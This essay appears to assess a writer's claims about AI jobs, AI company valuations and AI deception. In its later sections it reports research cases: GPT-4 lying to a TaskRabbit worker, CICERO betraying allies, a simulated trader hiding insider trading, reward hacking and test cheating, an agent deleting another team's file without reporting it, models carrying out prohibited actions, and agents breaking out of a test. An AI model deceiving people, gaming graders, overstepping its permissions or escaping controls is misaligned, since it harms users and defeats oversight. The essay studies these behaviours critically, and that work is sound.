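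His doubts about the rapid destruction of jobs have held up better. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers attribute the shortfall to employers not hiring rather than to layoffs. The MIT study found signs of this in 2025, when more than 80% of executives in technology and media expected to hire fewer people within two years.

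It is uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the huge pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. White-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out and well before agents could do much, so AI is unlikely to have started the decline. The data on entry-level jobs are more suggestive of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

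However, more recent figures in Irwin (2026), *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, show that American employers had 214,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two fields that seem especially exposed to AI. The layoff rate stayed at 1%, near its historic low. But openings do not always lead to hires, and the hiring rate did not change. AI had not rapidly destroyed the labour market by the end of 2026, but it may have begun to make some careers harder to enter.

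### Valuations

Pomeroy's "strong case" that some AI companies were overvalued is based on comparing their prices with their *current* finances, and by that measure they were certainly expensive. Kahn reported that in August 2025 OpenAI had just had its first month with $1 billion in revenue, and that share sales valued it at $500 billion. That is about 42 times a year's revenue at that rate. But a high price may be justified if a company grows fast enough. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. If a company priced at 42 times its revenue grew that much and its price stayed the same, it would then be priced at 3.5 times its revenue.

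Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts the company's value at the end of the day at $1.3 trillion. That is about 19 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

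Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, calls Anthropic "nowhere near profitable", and its net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion. Most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grows as the notes gain value, so it is a poor guide to whether the business covers its costs. Nolan reports a much smaller operating loss of $567 million, about 3% of revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. The operating loss came mainly from computing power that Anthropic had bought at high short-term prices.

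The bigger risk is that growth slows. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, and price cuts and discounts cost the company about $600 million between the two. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimated that revenue barely grew from July to September. He linked the slowdown to the collapsing share prices of companies such as CoreWeave, which borrowed tens of billions of dollars to rent out computing power for AI. Pomeroy's warning included suppliers, and it now looks justified for these companies.

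For Anthropic the question is still open. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A few more years of fast growth would make that affordable, but if Blodget is right that growth has nearly stopped, it is far more than the company can pay.

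## Whether AI can deceive people without being conscious

Pomeroy's 2024 Big Think article "AI can strategically lie to humans. Are we in trouble?" covers research on AI systems that mislead people. The article seems to clash with his scepticism, because if language models only imitate, as he concluded from the experiment with children, it is hard to see how one could come up with a strategy for lying.

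### What counts as deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A chatbot that gets a date wrong causes a false belief, but this is only an error unless such false beliefs follow a pattern that serves some other end, such as winning a game or pleasing the user.

Park and colleagues' definition of deception does not mention consciousness. On the traditional definition, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. Park and colleagues leave out both conditions because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions. Biologists use the word "deception" in a similar way. A stick insect deceives birds by looking like a twig, which it does without planning to, because birds ate the insects that looked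 less like twigs. Training similarly favours whatever behaviour scores well, which sometimes includes misleading people.

Park and colleagues think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. On this view, a system has a goal if we need that goal to explain its behavior, and the system probably doesn't have to be conscious.

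The drawback of the definition is that it is so broad. Language models sometimes repeat popular myths, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may give you arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because the models are trained to predict likely text, not to tell the truth, but most people would call it a mistake. The word "strategically" in Pomeroy's title implies something narrower, in which a system works out that misleading someone would help it finish a task.

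Big Think's interview with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, *Why the 21st century could bring a new "consciousness winter"*, is a useful companion to Pomeroy's article. Hoel defines consciousness as the stream of experience that vanishes in dreamless sleep. By that definition, a program could mislead a customer whether or not it is conscious. If AI becomes generally intelligent, Hoel expects "the median take" to be that it is intelligent but not conscious. People might then decide that consciousness doesn't matter much, and research on it could dwindle, as it did for much of the twentieth century.

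This is Hoel's forecast of what most people will think, not a finding about AI. He says the field still lacks even "a very attractive draft theory" of consciousness. He also speculates that a conscious AI might be more trustworthy than a language model, though humans are conscious and can be untrustworthy.

### A CAPTCHA, a board game and a stock tip

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told GPT-4 to hire a person on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve one. When the worker asked whether GPT-4 was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

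A human experimenter gave GPT-4 hints several times when it got stuck, so the test does not show that it could have run the whole operation alone. But Park and colleagues report that nobody suggested lying, and that GPT-4 reasoned explicitly that it should deceive the worker. GPT-4 therefore seems to have come up with the lie itself, although a single conversation cannot show how often it would lie.

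The next case is CICERO, a system Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players make and break alliances while trying to conquer Europe. Meta tried to make CICERO honest by training it on a "truthful" subset of its data and training it to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. One of the developers said it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

Park and colleagues went through Meta's game records and found otherwise. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany so. They report that CICERO won that game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

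Meta argued that each message matched CICERO's plan at the time, so a broken promise would mean only that the plan had changed. That can't explain the North Sea promise, because CICERO had already agreed on the attack when it made the promise. Park and colleagues picked out examples and did not count how often CICERO deceived people, which weakens their evidence because their definition requires deception to be systematic.

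In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm. Its manager told it that the firm needed better results, and a colleague passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had also been told that trading on such tips was illegal and that management disapproved of it. It traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs, and in about nine out of ten of those, it then hid the real reason from the manager.

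The second rate applies only to runs in which GPT-4 had already broken the rules, so it traded and lied in roughly two thirds of all runs. The researchers had also designed the scenario to encourage misconduct, and GPT-4 traded on the tip less often when they removed some of the pressure. The study shows that a model trained to be honest can lie without anyone telling it to, but it doesn't measure how often models lie in ordinary use.

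### Why training might produce deception

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher and one of Park's co-authors, argues that we should expect more cases like these, because a system trained to complete a task will probably deceive people if doing so helps it complete the task.

The argument applies most directly to reinforcement learning. A training program has the system attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose a system misleads people in 1% of its attempts, and that misleading attempts succeed 90% of the time while honest ones succeed 60% of the time. If each round strengthens the two behaviours in proportion to their success rates, the odds of a misleading attempt rise by half every round. After ten rounds the system misleads people in about 37% of its attempts, and after twenty in about 97%.

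The same calculation shows how the argument can fail. If the graders catch a share c of the misleading attempts and mark them as failures, misleading attempts succeed only 0.9 × (1 − c) of the time. Once c is above one third, honest attempts succeed more often than misleading ones, and training makes deception rarer. Real training is much messier, but how much deception it produces will still depend on how good the grading is.

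An early example of poor grading comes from Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, who trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball using the approval of people watching through a camera. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the people approved. The system was not explicitly aware of anyone watching, as Park and colleagues note, so this is perhaps the clearest case of an AI deceiving people without any thought of doing so.

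One objection is that bluffing is part of some games. Pluribus, a poker program, made a large bet without the best cards and scared professional players into folding, but this was within the rules and wronged nobody. Betrayal is part of Diplomacy too. A program that bluffs in a game may have no tendency to lie anywhere else, so these cases are weak evidence about AI in general. The objection doesn't apply to the TaskRabbit worker, who was not playing a game. CICERO is also more worrying than Pluribus, because its developers had tried to make it honest and thought they had succeeded.

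Another objection is that a language model only predicts text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots", which string words together without understanding them. Shanahan and colleagues compare a model's answers to role play. Park and colleagues reply that a model can learn to play deceptive roles, and that researchers can still check whether its words leave people with true or false beliefs. This reply is enough to establish harm, because the worker was fooled even if the model was only predicting text.

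Knowing whether a model is playing a role helps predict what it will do next. If it deceives because a scenario casts it as a desperate trader, a different prompt may make it honest, but a habit of deception learned in training could appear under many prompts. The effect of pressure in the trading study suggests that the role explains at least part of GPT-4's behaviour.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's false statements do not always come from ignorance. Zou and colleagues found a pattern in a model's internal numbers that correlated with truthfulness. When they strengthened it, the model named Mount Everest as the highest mountain even after being told to lie. When they weakened it, the model said the highest mountain was in the United States, even though the user had asked for a fact. The researchers forced this lie, so the experiment shows only that a model can produce a falsehood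 while having the right answer available.

### How an imitator could have a strategy

Human writing contains many examples of lying, in fraud cases, spy novels and advice on getting out of dinner invitations, so a model trained on it has plenty to imitate. People who can't see well do have trouble with visual puzzles, so GPT-4's excuse was familiar and fit the situation. When CICERO went offline for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest this answer may have won the player's trust, but it also looks like something a language model would pick up from human players.

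On this account, Pomeroy's two positions are compatible. A con artist who has only copied other people's cons can still steal people's savings. Strategic deception takes more than repetition, because the lie has to suit the listener and the task, but adapting it may be no more inventive than choosing a teapot to draw a circle.

Imitation can't explain everything, though. Pluribus learned its strategy, including bluffing, by playing against copies of itself, with no data from human games. The robot hand had no text to learn from either. Both systems tried many behaviours during training and kept the ones that scored well.

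A language model can learn to deceive through both imitation and rewards. Its training text may supply the first few lies, like the 1% in the example above, and rewards can then make the successful ones common or combine them into something new. The claim that AI only imitates, which the new mathematical proofs already contradict, is therefore unreliable for deception too. Pomeroy's "for now, at least" allows for this, but GPT-4 had been trained partly on human approval by the time he wrote about its lies, so the claim already needed qualifying in 2024. Such training gives him a better reason to worry about deception, although it weakens his case that AI doesn't innovate.

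### Cheating and reward-seeking in 2026

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test for reward-seeking in language models. A reward-seeker does what it believes its grader will reward, but a model whose goal is to help its user may do the same. For example, a model that adopts a style of code after learning that the grader prefers it may have inferred that the user likes that style too.

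The researchers therefore trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents, which taught them that the grader would reward one thing and the users or developers wanted another. The versions came from different stages of a training run that had no safety training. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward. That isn't deception in itself, and this was a single run. But the result fits the first premise of Goldstein's argument, that training aims a system at a score, because the aim grew stronger as training went on.

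AI agents can evidently find cheats on their own, but they also readily imitate each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, with no teammate's work to copy. Of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with nothing to copy, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

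How often a model cheats depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety, gave the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) reports the figures for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
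|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Cheating rates among Google DeepMind's models range from 8% to 63%, so training with rewards does not produce a fixed rate of cheating. That fits the calculation above, in which better grading reverses the result. Cheating is also a wider category than deception. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. The agent overstepped its authority by deleting the file, but only the missing report could have misled anyone.

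Some cheating by AI models is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for prohibited actions in its tests, and had not prompted any model to cheat. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Low rates of cheating are only partly reassuring, since OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what it can learn from its own alignment tests.

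### From deception to extinction

Pomeroy separates the question of whether AI can deceive people from whether it could wipe them out. He quotes Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, who dismisses the idea of extinction. He also presents Park's view that people should act even though the danger is uncertain. Park was blunter in an interview with Missoula Current, calling it "very reasonable to take this risk very, very seriously" and naming human extinction as a possible result.

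Pomeroy is right to keep the two apart. To take over, an AI system would have to pursue a harmful goal for a long time, act in many places and stop people from correcting it. Deception would help with all of this, but none of the three cases comes close to a takeover. A more recent incident is somewhat closer. Eastmoney reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but their goal was only to find the answers to the test.

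Park's argument from uncertainty is weak by itself, because almost nothing can be ruled out. But many of the measures Park and colleagues propose would be worth having even if AI posed no risk of extinction. They want companies to tell customers when they're talking to a chatbot, and more research on detecting AI deception. Both would help against fraud, since scammers already use AI to imitate the voices of people's relatives.

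Some researchers are much more alarmed than Pomeroy was. Paul Christiano, who led the work on the robot hand, has long warned that AI systems could take over. Goldstein's argument gives one reason to take such warnings seriously, because a system trained to get high scores may learn to game the grading instead of helping people.

OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. But *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reproduces an exchange in which a critic objected that a low rate of cheating is not the same as alignment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed, writing that such measures "will break discontinuously", although he still thought Astra was more aligned than Sol.

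The researcher Ege Erdil doubts that a burst of progress is coming and expects AI to take a long time to automate all work. Those doubts are about how soon AI will be powerful enough to take over, and they don't affect Goldstein's argument. If Erdil is right, developers have more time to improve their grading.
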